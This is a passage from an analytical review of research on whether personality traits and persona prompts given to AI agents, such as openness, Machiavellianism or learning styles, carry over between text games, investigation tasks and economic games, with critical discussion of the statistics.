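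In the design that PANDA builds on, the agent adjusts its estimate of a command's value towards the points it has just received plus the discounted value of the best command on the next turn. The classifier's label is not part of either term, so an agent with an openness bias does not learn that curiosity is valuable. The profile can affect the learned values only by changing which situations the agent encounters.

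### Scores in 15 games

Lim and colleagues trained each agent for up to 15,000 steps and averaged its scores over the last 50 play-throughs and three separate runs. In ten of the 25 games, agents of every type scored no points in over 90% of attempts, so the comparison uses only the other 15. The agent with no profile had an average score of 5.6.

| Trait | High profile | Low profile | p, high against low |
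|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.5 | 4.4 | below 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.014 |
| Extraversion | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.944 |
| Agreeableness | 5.8 | 5.4 | 0.065 |
| Neuroticism | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.432 |
| Psychopathy | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.009 |
| Machiavellianism | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.014 |
| Narcissism | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.035 |

These scores appear to be percentages of the maximum, since the paper compares them directly with percentages for earlier agents. Even the best agents got little further than the opening of most games.

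The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and give the chance of a difference at least this large if the profile had no effect. The test ranks the score differences between two agents across the games by size, then adds up the ranks of those that go against the general trend. For high against low openness the sum was 0, because the high-openness agent scored more in all 15 games. The high-openness agent also beat the agent with no profile (p = 0.002), which in turn beat the low-openness agent (p = 0.002). The Friedman test, which checks whether the three agents finish in the same order from game to game, gave 25.2 out of a possible 30. The order high, none, low appeared in 11 games, compared with the two or three (about one in six) expected if the profiles made no difference.

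The evidence for Machiavellianism is much weaker. Neither the high nor the low profile differed reliably from no profile (p = 0.39 and 0.93), and Lim and colleagues count only one game where the high profile scored above no profile and the low profile scored below it. The difference between high and low has a p-value of 0.014, but the researchers made this comparison for eight traits. If no trait had any effect, at least one of eight independent comparisons would have a p-value this low about one time in nine.

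The game-by-game scores in the paper's appendix give the low-openness agent an average of 5.0, not 4.4, but this discrepancy doesn't change the openness result. With either set of scores, the high-openness agent scores higher than the low-openness agent in all 15 games, and the full order appears in 11.

The agent with no profile is a less reliable baseline than it looks. In Zork1, all 16 profiles scored higher than it did, including low openness. Its results there varied widely between runs, so one bad run may have lowered its average. It may also be that almost any bias helps an agent that is stuck. Comparing a trait's high and low profiles avoids the problem.

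### Whether the agents acted in character

Lim and colleagues also examined the agents' moves, because a higher score does not show that an agent is more open. They counted how often each agent made moves rated high and low in its trait, relative to the agent with no profile, and subtracted the low figure from the high one. A result of zero means the agent was no more inclined to the trait than the agent with no profile. They did this for the first and last 50 play-throughs of training.

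| Trait | High profile, first 50 | High profile, last 50 | Low profile, first 50 | Low profile, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.58 | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.44 | 0.02 | −0.88 | −0.49 |
| Psychopathy | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −0.58 |

Both agents became more open during training, but the low-openness agent changed much more, so the gap between them fell from 1.45 to 0.75. One would expect this if the games' rewards push every agent towards open moves, reinforcing the high-openness agent's bias and counteracting the low-openness agent's.

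By the end of training, the high-Machiavellianism agent was hardly more Machiavellian than an agent with no profile. The classifier still gave the same bonus and the game was the same. Only the agent's knowledge of its rewards had changed, and this probably masked the bias. The low-Machiavellianism agent remained distinct, so the bias still had some effect.

By this measure, the high-psychopathy agent made relatively fewer psychopathic moves than the agent with no profile throughout training. It was the only one of the 16 profiles that shifted behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. The gap between the high and low profiles narrowed during training for every one of the eight traits except narcissism.

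The agents' movements were also recorded directly in Zork1. The high-openness agent visited distant places 1.20 times per play-through on average, compared with 0.83 for the agent without a profile and 0.30 for the low-openness agent. Their play-throughs lasted an average of 57, 46 and 40 steps respectively, so they made about 2.1, 1.8 and 0.8 of these visits per 100 steps. Low openness clearly kept an agent close to the start. High openness had a much smaller effect, and about half of its extra visits over the agent without a profile came from playing for longer. The difference between those two agents is also within the range of variation between runs.

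### What the games reward

Infocom's designers hid treasures and puzzles in distant rooms, so it makes sense that an agent that explores does well. Lim and colleagues investigated this by using GPT-4 to match moves in expert walkthroughs of all 25 games to the 16 profiles. High openness was the most common match, at 18.6%, compared with 2.1% for low openness and 4.2% for high Machiavellianism.

Lim and colleagues suggest that openness helps because exploring earns points, and they are probably right. But this also makes the score a poor measure of openness, because an agent that has only learned to earn points will explore too. The agent with no profile seems to have done so. Its choices agreed with those of the high-openness agent 18.8% of the time, more than with any other profile, and with those of the low-openness agent 11.6% of the time.

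Hendrycks and colleagues rewrote five of the 25 games, which originally gave a learning agent no points, to reward exploration and solved puzzles. Four of the five (Moonmist, Suspect, Witness and Border Zone) are among the 15 games in PANDA's averages. In those four, the high-openness agent beat the low-openness agent by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.7 in the other eleven. Most of the extra gap comes from low-openness agents doing badly. This is consistent with openness helping more where exploration is rewarded, but four games are too few to prove it. The added rewards also cannot explain the advantage in the other eleven games.

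The same confusion can make ordinary players look antisocial. Lim and colleagues had three people play the games and compared their choices with the agents' choices. The high-psychopathy agent matched the players best, at 28.8%, followed by the high-Machiavellianism agent, at 19.9%. The figure for the high-openness agent was 11.9%. These results don't show that the players were psychopaths, because a game can require moves that are labelled psychopathic. In Zork1, the player has to kill a troll to get past it, and "kill troll with sword" counts as a highly psychopathic move.

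An agent can also do more harm without becoming more inclined to cause it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues found that, for most of the agents they compared, those that got further in the games also did more harm, because they had more opportunities to do so. An openness bias could therefore increase the number of harmful acts by leading the agent to more people and objects. To measure an antisocial trait, an experimenter has to count opportunities for harm as well as harmful acts.

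These games also don't reward antisocial conduct in the way that they reward exploring. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded moves in the walkthroughs were immoral. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues tilted the list of commands towards harmful ones, the agent completed 3.49% of the games on average, compared with 3.76% for the agent tilted away from them. This may partly explain why Machiavellianism faded during training and openness did not. Training teaches the agent to make moves that earn points, which supports a bias towards such moves but works against a bias towards moves that earn nothing.

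A game that took points away for wandering would separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the reward. If the high-openness agent still explored more than the low-openness agent in that game, the reward could not be the reason. PANDA's formula suggests that the difference between the agents should be clear when the penalty is small and almost disappear once the penalty is much larger than the bonus.

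### A recurring bias is not a carried trait

Each agent learned a single game, so the 15 games are not 15 tests of one open agent. The code that Lim and colleagues published takes one game and one trait per run, and their paper gives a training time of up to 12 hours for each game. With 17 kinds of agent, 25 games and three runs of each, this comes to at least 1,275 separate runs. The high-openness agents in Zork1 and Moonmist have the same design, classifier and bonus, but neither uses anything the other learned.

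The experiment is like having one coach sit with a different beginner at each of 15 games and keep suggesting the unfamiliar option. If nearly all the beginners explore more than usual, the coach's advice works in many games. But no beginner has played a second game, so nobody knows whether any of them would explore there, with or without the coach.

PANDA therefore provides evidence of a recurring bias, meaning that the same influence changes behaviour in a similar way in several environments. Transfer, in the sense used here, requires a carried trait, which is a tendency that an agent acquires in one environment and shows in another. A recurring bias can be just as useful to a game designer who is content to leave the classifier attached, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to show the same tendency without the classifier.

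Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, completely separated the learned policy from the bias. They used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which every choice is labelled for conduct such as deception and manipulation. Despite its name, it does not measure the personality trait. They trained agents in ten of the games to maximise points alone, and attached classifiers only afterwards. An agent without a classifier manipulated other characters 67% more than a player choosing at random. When its choices came from an equal mixture of its own policy and a classifier that steered it away from manipulation, it manipulated them 16% less than the random player.

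Mujtaba and colleagues did not retrain the agent or change its learned values, so the restraint came from the classifier and would disappear without it. Combining the agent with the classifier also cut its score from 29.7 to 15.6 points, averaged over all the kinds of conduct they targeted, while a random player earned 12.0. The classifiers had learned from other games in the set and transferred some of what they learned to new games, but the agents did not.

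There is a good argument that PANDA does show a general disposition. Its classifier learned from sentences about living rooms and factory floors, and PANDA used the same classifier for every game. It still separated high, none and low in the predicted order in 11 of 15 games, with settings as different as a circus and a pirate-era sea voyage. The trait depends on the classifier, but a person's curiosity can also depend on one part of the brain and still be that person's disposition. If the agent is the whole system, including the classifier, then it has a tendency that recurs across environments.

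This reply is right about the whole system, but it does not establish a general disposition. All 15 games describe a scene in words, take short commands and award points for progress, and most of them reward exploring. The result supports a disposition to make open moves in text adventures of this type. Even that is partly an inference, because the researchers report visits to distant places only for Zork1 and mostly scores for the other games. The classifier could in principle rate offers in a negotiation instead of game commands, but nobody knows whether an agent with that bias would bargain in a way people would call open.

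### Taking the classifier away

To settle the question, an experiment would need to compare agents trained with high openness, low openness and no personality profile, and change only one variable at a time.

| Classifier | Game | What a lasting difference between high and low would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attached | The training game | The bias works while it is present |
| Removed | The training game | The agents have learned different habits for this game |
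| Removed | A new game | The agents have carried a trait |

PANDA's main results belong in the first row, but one smaller analysis comes close to the second. Lim and colleagues took situations in which the walkthrough calls for a highly psychopathic move, such as attacking the troll, and gave the trained networks each situation with ten possible commands. They calculated the probability of each choice from the networks' learned values, apparently without the classifier's bonus. The high-psychopathy network gave the psychopathic move a probability of 25.5%, and the low-psychopathy network gave it 1.4%. For high and low Machiavellianism, the figures were 20.7% and 13.0%.

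So the bias seems to affect what an agent learns, probably because an agent biased towards attacking the troll attacks it often enough to discover that this is rewarded. But the effect is not specific to the trait. High and low extraversion produced probabilities of 18.1% and 1.1%, almost as large a gap as for psychopathy. The knowledge that killing one troll is rewarded also applies only to Zork1, so it would not make an agent ruthless in Moonmist.

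There is no result for the third row, and getting one would take some care. The network reads text, so it can run in a game it has never seen, but training on one game gives it little basis for judging commands in another. A high-openness and a low-openness agent might both play badly, and their similar behaviour would then be little evidence about the trait. A better experiment would train a single network on a dozen games at once with the classifier attached, then remove the classifier and test the network on unseen games. It would measure visits to distant rooms per 100 moves instead of points, and would include some games where exploring earns nothing. A language model avoids this difficulty and can play a series of investigation games with one persona prompt.

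## The same persona in tasks that differ only in their story

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Yixuan Wang, James Lester and Shashank Srivastava gave language models persona prompts and had them play three investigation games with the same rules but different stories. Each persona prompt stayed the same across the games, so the experiment directly tests whether the persona's effects transfer, whereas PANDA's agents each learned only one game. The personas clearly affected play within each game, but most did not produce a recognisable pattern across all three.

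### Three games with the same rules

In the first game the agent is a student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second it is a support engineer with an urgent computer fault to fix, and in the third it is a detective looking into a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game has four stages in a fixed order. The detective, for example, has to work out the type of crime, the culprit, the place and the method.

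The agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move between six locations. It may consult each source only once per stage and has a limited number of turns, so it cannot try everything. After each stage the software clears the model's context and passes on only the answer, so that an early advantage doesn't build up.

The shared rules make the comparison useful. Without them, a "methodical" agent might read a lot in a medical task and little in a repair task only because the repair task had few documents. When the stages, types of action and limits are the same, a difference in behaviour is much more likely to come from the story.

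The ten personas are learning styles from educational psychology. The "social collaborative" persona prefers to learn through conversation, "methodical thorough" reads carefully and verifies, and "big-picture conceptual" looks for patterns and skims the details. Each prompt also includes a one- or two-sentence reminder for every stage. This text stays the same in all three games, while the agent's role and the names of people and objects change. The prompts leave out orders such as "always read before talking", because these would make transfer trivial.

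The study used three models: Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. On each model, each of the ten personas played seven scenarios three times in each of three games, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

### What the story changed

All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. These are the averages for GPT-4o, as shares of all reading, talking, testing and moving:

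| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Theft | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The researchers call these tendencies narrative priors: habits of action that a story triggers regardless of the decisions the task requires. They suggest that models learn these habits from their training text, where medical stories involve consultations, computer problems involve documentation and crime stories involve forensic work.

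For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in behaviour as the persona did. The persona explained more than the story only for the fourth type of action, moving, and only on Llama (25% against 21%). Persona had a statistically significant effect in every case.

Two further experiments on GPT-4o support the idea of narrative priors. In one, the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes, so that "read" became "ACTION_ALPHA" and "talk" became "ACTION_BETA". If the verbs had caused the differences between games, those differences should have shrunk. Instead, talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52% of actions, and reading in the computer game stayed at about 59%. Testing in the theft game also rose, from 18% to 32%, but with only seven sessions per game, that increase could easily be due to chance.

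The other experiment added a fourth game, in which a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish. The researchers preregistered a prediction that agents would talk more in this game than the average for the first three, because cooking involves working with other people. The result was 21%, against an average of 18%. This is a fairly weak confirmation, because the computer game's 6% lowers the average and the kitchen game's figure was only slightly above the theft game's.

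The games may differ in more than their story. The computer game has five characters and the others have seven, which is too small a difference to explain a fivefold gap in talking. But agents that read more in the computer game also solved it more often (correlations of 0.32 to 0.35), so its documents may contain more of the information an agent needs, and an agent could discover this as it plays. The researchers argue that agents were not simply adapting to what worked, because talking in the disease game and testing in the theft game did not generally help. Those results are mixed, since more talking went with less success on GPT-4o (−0.29) but slightly more on Llama (+0.18).

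Other work has found that the story has large effects when the incentives are exactly equal. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call two descriptions of a game equivalent if they offer the same actions with the same payoffs under different names. They reanalysed published results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of trials when the story was a business meeting and in 98.7% when it was a conversation between friends. But the friends were described as looking for a compromise, which hinted at what the players wanted, so GPT-4 may have pursued different goals in the two versions despite the equal payoffs.

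More recent models vary in how much such changes affect them. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios made the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash choose the best outcome for everyone 15 to 30 percentage points less often, but hardly affected Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Recognising a persona in another game

The ratio of 5 to 31 is the main result, but it is weak evidence about transfer, which depends on the interaction between persona and story. If the methodical persona reads 5 points more than the others in all three games, it transfers perfectly, no matter how much more everyone reads in the computer game.

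The ratio also depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. Ten styles of careful investigator differ less than a hermit and a gossip would. More extreme personas would probably explain more of the variance in the same games.

The researchers came closer to measuring transfer by training a classifier to identify the persona from 16 features of a session, such as the share of actions spent talking, the number of turns per stage and the share of locations visited. When trained and tested on the same game, it was right 31.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the social persona in 90.5% of sessions in the computer game, but never identified the "effortful learner", who reads slowly and persists, in the theft game. When it was trained on one game and tested on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%.

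A change in the overall level of a behaviour between games can produce that drop even if the personas keep their rank order, so the drop alone does not show that the traits failed to transfer. After training on the computer game, where agents rarely talk, the classifier labelled 96.7% of sessions in the disease game "social collaborative". It had apparently learned to treat frequent talking as a sign of the social persona, and nearly everyone talks a lot in the disease game. In four of the six combinations of training and test game, it gave more than 70% of sessions the same label. After training on the theft game, its labels were more varied but still no more accurate than chance, so the change in level may not be the only problem. A fairer test would compare each agent with other agents in the same game.

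### The Behavioral Consistency Index

The Behavioral Consistency Index makes that comparison. The researchers average each of a persona's 16 features within a game, subtract the mean of the ten personas in that game and divide by their standard deviation. This removes the situation effect. For example, suppose the average persona spends 6% of its actions talking in the computer game, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A persona that spends 14% of its actions talking scores (14 − 6) / 4 = +2. If it spends 29% talking in the disease game, where the average is also 29%, it scores 0, even though it talks about twice as much.

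Each persona has a profile of 16 scores in each game. The index is the average of the three correlations between these profiles: disease with computer, disease with theft, and computer with theft. A value of +1 means the persona differs from the others in the same pattern in all three games, and a value near 0 means its pattern in one game does not help predict its pattern in another.

An invented persona with only four features shows how this works:

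| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | +1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Computer fault | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Theft | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 |

The values in each row add up to 0 and their squares add up to 6, so the correlation between two rows is the sum of their products divided by 6. For the computer and theft games this is (1 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 6 = +0.83. For disease and computer it is −2/6 = −0.33, and for disease and theft it is 1/6 = +0.17. The index is the average of the three, +0.22. This average does not show that the persona is very sociable in two games and not at all sociable in the third.

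The social persona on GPT-4o had almost exactly these results. Its correlations were +0.76 between the computer and theft tasks, −0.23 between disease and computer, and +0.13 between disease and theft, for an average of +0.22.

The index has some weaknesses. It is a correlation, so it measures the shape of a profile but not its size, and a persona that barely differs from the others can still get a high score. Three of the 16 features are different measures of talking, so a single habit of talking can raise the index through all three. To see how high the index gets by chance, the researchers shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times, and 5% of the shuffled values exceeded +0.33.

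By this standard, the answer depends on the model. On Llama, at least five of the ten personas passed, led by the social persona at +0.80 and "confident decisive" at +0.73. On GPT-4o, none did, and the highest index was +0.28. On gpt-oss-120b, the "quick intuitive" persona reached +0.52, but the social persona fell short at +0.29. The ranking of the personas on one model was a poor predictor of their ranking on another (correlations below 0.24). "Confident decisive", for example, had an index of −0.15 on gpt-oss-120b.

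Still, there are too many positive results to dismiss as chance. Five personas had a positive index on all three models, and only one or two would be expected to if the signs were random. Adding the kitchen game hardly changed the ranking of personas on GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.95), though half of the pairs of games in the new index were already in the old one. Averages for the three new pairs alone, calculated from the published figures, rank the personas in much the same order as the original pairs did (a correlation of about 0.87). For the five most consistent personas, these averages are between +0.16 and +0.28. Some personas on GPT-4o therefore seem to carry a faint pattern from game to game.

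The researchers recommend selecting personas with a high index, and report that selecting the top five doubles the classifier's accuracy across games, from 10.4% to 21.0%. Much of this improvement comes from having fewer personas in the test. With five personas, a classifier that gives every session the same label scores 20% if that label belongs to one of the five. Accuracy was about 36% with three selected personas and about 14% with seven, where such a classifier would score 33% and 14%. Selection did make a difference, since random sets of five averaged only 13.1%, perhaps because it kept the persona whose label the classifier favoured. In one much better result, on gpt-oss-120b, a classifier trained on the theft game recognised 46.7% of sessions in the computer game.

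### Words that name an action

Wang, Lester and Srivastava use what they call behavioural anchors to explain why some personas carry over better than others. In the simplest sense, an anchor is a phrase in the persona that corresponds directly to an available action. "Conversation" is an anchor because the agent can choose to talk, but "overall concepts" isn't, because it doesn't match any action the agent can select.

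They formally define an anchor differently, as a feature on which the persona differs from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in all three games. The number of these anchors explains 65% of the variation in the index across the 30 combinations of persona and model. But the anchor count and the index are calculated from the same scores, so a persona that deviates in the same direction in every game will have both many anchors and a high index. The relationship therefore cannot show that the words in the persona cause the consistency.

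To test whether the wording itself mattered, the researchers rewrote the social persona for GPT-4o. They replaced "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" with "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which has no word for talking. They ran 63 sessions with each version. The index fell from +0.22 to +0.01, a drop that random relabelling would produce about 3% of the time.

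The researchers describe this as a 95% reduction, which is accurate but makes it sound larger than it was. The original index was already below the +0.33 that marks the limit of chance, and most of the fall came from one pair of games, computer and theft, whose correlation went from +0.76 to +0.22. The scores for talking are easier to interpret:

| Game | Original persona | Rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|
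| Disease | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Computer fault | +0.88 | +0.34 |
| Theft | +0.72 | +0.15 |

The rewritten persona still talked more than average in every game, but the margin was only about a third as large as before. Besides changing the anchors, the rewrite introduced academic jargon ("dialogic sense-making"), which a model may act on less because it is obscure. A plain description with no action word, such as "warm, curious about people and happiest in company", would be a better control.

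A second rewrite, of the "coverage-focused" persona, which aims to "examine each available resource once", lowered the index from +0.86 to +0.37. This large drop is very unlikely to be chance, and the index was still above the limit of chance after the rewrite. The starting value is puzzling because the same persona on the same model had an index of about 0 in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The correlation between the computer and theft games fell only slightly, from about 0.88 to 0.82, so whatever carried over between those two games did not depend on the deleted words.

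The "quick intuitive" persona is the best counterexample to a simple link between action words and the index, because it contains none of the words on the researchers' list but has the second-highest average index of the ten. The coverage-focused persona contains four and ranks ninth, probably because its words apply to every type of action and so favour none. Across the ten personas, the number of action words did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognised a persona in another game.

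However, the description of the quick persona is fairly concrete. The persona "skims for key points" and prefers to "move on rather than lingering", and the agent is reminded at each stage to "move efficiently". These phrases describe how to use the options on the menu, though they don't name any of them, and the number of turns per stage measures the effect. Perhaps a persona carries over when its description specifies what to do or how to do it in terms that apply to every game. That would account for both the social and the quick persona. It would also mean that the list of action words was too narrow, so the failure of the word count is weak evidence against the theory.

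### Other traits and newer models

These results all come from investigation games with the same four stages, including the kitchen game. A persona might carry over better or worse between an investigation and a planning task. Learning styles are also narrower than the Big Five traits, and most of them describe how someone gathers information.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the Big Five and reports a different balance between persona and context. A model conversed as an ordinary chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, with or without an instruction to have a certain trait. For neuroticism, the instruction explained about 93% of the variance in the trait the model expressed, and the role mattered little. For openness, the role explained 42% and the instruction 25%. For conscientiousness, the interaction between instruction and role explained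 the most, at 20%, so the same instruction had different effects in different roles. There is probably no single answer to whether context or persona matters more.

But that experiment measured how a personality comes across in conversation, and a model can sound anxious without acting differently. Personas seem easier to recognise in writing than in choices. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier identified which of 43 personas had written a post or comment 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance. The classifier in the investigation games used only actions, and its accuracy within a single game was about three times chance.

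*MatrAIx* (2026) tested newer models in several environments, including surveys, websites and coding. An AI judge decided whether agents had kept to individual attributes of their personas. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 91.5% of 400 trials and GPT-5.6-sol in 79.2%. Both did better on coding attributes, such as how to name things and write comments, where Opus scored 100% and GPT-5.6-sol 91%. Agents found it harder to avoid telling stories. Opus managed this in three of five trials in surveys and on websites, and in one of five in desktop applications. These results fit the idea that concrete directions work best, but there were very few trials for each attribute, and the judge was also Opus 4.8, which may have favoured its own work.

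These results make it unlikely that newer models ignore their personas. But none of these experiments changed a task's story while keeping its rules fixed, so they don't show whether a broad trait carries over to a new story any better than it did with GPT-4o.

### A disposition or an instruction?

If the social persona carries over only because it contains the word "conversation", the model may have no sociable disposition and just be following an instruction. Similarly, a shop assistant who has been told to offer every customer coffee will seem hospitable in any branch that has a coffee machine. In a branch without one, only an assistant who is actually hospitable will find another way to make customers welcome.

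To tell whether an AI persona is a general disposition, we need to know whether it changes behaviour that its description doesn't mention. A description that names actions isn't necessarily just an instruction, because descriptions of human traits name actions too. The extraversion scale of the Mini-IPIP, for example, includes an item about talking to many different people at parties, but extraverts also do many things that the questionnaire leaves out. It also shouldn't matter that a model's tendency began with a sentence in a prompt, since people acquire habits from being told what to do.

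*Consistent but Biased* provides the most direct evidence, from models in use in October 2026. It simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discuss patients with a spinal condition and one of them, the chair, decides on treatment. It replayed the same medical evidence for each of 20 cases and changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. Each persona had two versions. One set rules of conduct, while the other described only traits and motives, such as an authority's need to be right, and could not include words like "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay".

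| Chair's persona | Operate now, with rules | Operate now, with traits alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

Traits alone therefore produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. The avoidant chair also ordered 4.2 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for a chair with no persona, although the avoidant description never mentioned tests. This increase is hard to explain as obedience to a named action, so it is evidence against a strong version of the theory of anchors.

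Other behaviours appeared rarely or never unless the prompt named them. With rules, the avoidant chair involved the family in the decision in 78% of runs. With traits alone it did so in 7.5%, even though its description included a wish to share the burden of a decision as widely as possible. The autocratic chair often left out a backup plan when given rules, but always included one with traits alone. The researchers point out that the missing behaviours would break norms of medical practice, and suggest that models' safety training may suppress them. If so, the traits are masked, and models with less of this training should show the behaviours. Until someone tests that, it is equally possible that the traits never extended to these behaviours. The experiment shows that a description can affect actions it doesn't name, but because all 20 cases concern the same condition, it doesn't show that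 the effect carries over to another kind of task.

A persona that affects behaviour for months may still work like a fixed instruction to repeat one action. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models including GPT-5.4-mini trade a single stock over 102 days as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. Models with personas traded differently from models without them. But some of the most stable results came from models that kept choosing the same action, largely regardless of the market or their own gains and losses. A loss-averse investor should behave differently after a loss than after a gain, and a model that always holds the stock does not. The Behavioral Consistency Index could give such a model a high score, because an agent that always takes the same action, such as talking, has a very consistent profile.

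Direct orders also work better in some stories than in others. Wang, Lester and Srivastava also replaced the personas with directives to spend at least 60% of actions on reading, talking or testing. These raised the chosen action in eight of nine combinations of directive and game, so they carried over far more reliably than the personas. The exception was the theft game, where the directive to test did not increase testing at all. The researchers suggest that the story had already pushed testing to its limit, but GPT-4o's agents normally spent only about 19% of their actions on testing in that game. An instruction can therefore fail in a new setting just as a disposition can, so we can't tell from a failure to transfer whether an agent had a disposition or was following an instruction.

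The social persona probably gives GPT-4o a conditional disposition, meaning that the agent tends to choose conversation somewhat more often than agents with other personas do when a game offers it. This could help someone who needs an agent to consult people before acting, though an explicit directive would be more dependable. The tendency is not enough evidence to call the agent sociable in general. An experimenter could test for that with a game that has no option to talk but has other ways of involving people, such as a noticeboard or the chance to share findings with another investigator. If the disposition is general, the agent should use these more than agents with other personas do, even though its description doesn't mention them.

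## The same persona under different payoffs and social situations

In the three investigation games, talking to someone used one action and provided information, whatever the story. When the payoffs change too, the same act can be generous in one game and selfish in another, so an agent with a fixed personality may have good reason to behave differently in each.

### One trait, different acts

In a common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always defects, a player who always cooperates earns 0 and a player who always defects earns 10. Against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move (tit-for-tat), always defecting earns 14 and always cooperating earns 30. The best possible total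 against tit-for-tat is 32, earned by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. A ruthless player who works this out will cooperate 90% of the time, almost as often as the most agreeable player.

It is just as hard to say what an agreeable agent should do in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer has €40 and offers €8. An agreeable responder might accept, because agreeable people are compliant and forgiving and because rejecting would cost the proposer €32. But a selfish responder should also accept, since €8 is better than nothing. A responder who rejects may be spiteful or may care strongly about fairness.

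A simple formula shows how one unchanging trait can lead to different acts. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest value of

own payoff + w × the other player's payoff

The weight w on the other player's payoff is 0 for a selfish agent, positive for a considerate one and negative for a spiteful one. If the other player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating instead of defecting changes the payoffs from 1 each to 0 for the agent and 5 for the other player. The agent loses 1 and the other player gains 4, so the agent cooperates if w is above 0.25.

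The table below applies this formula to single rounds. It adds two games, with payoffs from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026). In Chicken, both players do worst if both defect, like two drivers who head towards each other and refuse to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, both do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

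| Situation | Cooperates or accepts if w is above | Selfish agent (w = 0) | Considerate agent (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, other cooperates | 0.67 | defects | defects |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, other defects | 0.25 | defects | cooperates |
| Chicken, other cooperates | 0.25 | defects | cooperates |
| Chicken, other defects | −0.29 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Stag Hunt, other cooperates | −0.25 | cooperates | cooperates |
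| Stag Hunt, other defects | 2 | defects | defects |
| Ultimatum game, offer of €8 from €40 | −0.25 | accepts | accepts |

Each agent sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, although its weight never changes. The two agents also act identically in five of the seven situations, so an experimenter who tested them only there would find no difference between their profiles. A test of consistency should therefore check whether an agent does what its trait predicts in each game, not whether it cooperates equally often in all of them. The experimenter should write down those predictions before seeing any results, because otherwise someone could explain either accepting or rejecting an unfair offer as agreeable.

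The formula is too simple to supply these predictions by itself. It leaves out gratitude and resentment, so it makes the considerate agent cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which few considerate people would do. *M3-BENCH* (2026) instead states predictions in words for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. An agent high in openness should switch strategies when its incentives or partners change, while a conscientious agent should keep a stable policy. A steady rate of cooperation across such changes would then be evidence for conscientiousness and against openness.

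Broad predictions can fail even in a well-designed comparison. Phelps (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the same five roles, including a ruthless equities trader and a selfless philanthropist, in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that included tit-for-tat. Each role was predicted to play according to its description. This prediction is clear in the dictator game, where the trader should keep the money, but unclear against tit-for-tat, because the trader would profit from cooperating until the last round.

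### One steering direction in several games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of one profile under different payoffs. The study used activation steering on Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The model answered 50 everyday moral dilemmas, about subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, under instructions that favoured either selflessness or self-interest. Sun and Zhang used the two sets of answers to find a steering direction for altruism, and applied it with strength β while the model played six games. Because the direction came from everyday dilemmas, any effect on the model's play would be transfer to games.

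Without steering, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With steering at β = 3, it gave as much as $55. It also offered more as the proposer in an ultimatum game, paid more compensation in a game where it had previously caused the other player to lose $100, and cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same induced profile therefore changed choices in the expected direction in four games with different payoffs. But the games are fairly similar. In each, the model decides how much to give up for one anonymous stranger, which is close to Sun and Zhang's definition of altruism as benefiting others at a cost to oneself.

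An agent can also make a larger offer in the ultimatum game because it expects a low one to be rejected. In a trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the agent sends and the other player decides how much to return, so a selfish agent that expects a good return will send a lot. Sun and Zhang built a separate direction for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism direction did, so the model seems to represent expecting generosity partly separately from being generous. In all six games except the dictator game and the compensation game, the other player has a decision to make, and the agent's choice can depend on what it expects that decision to be.

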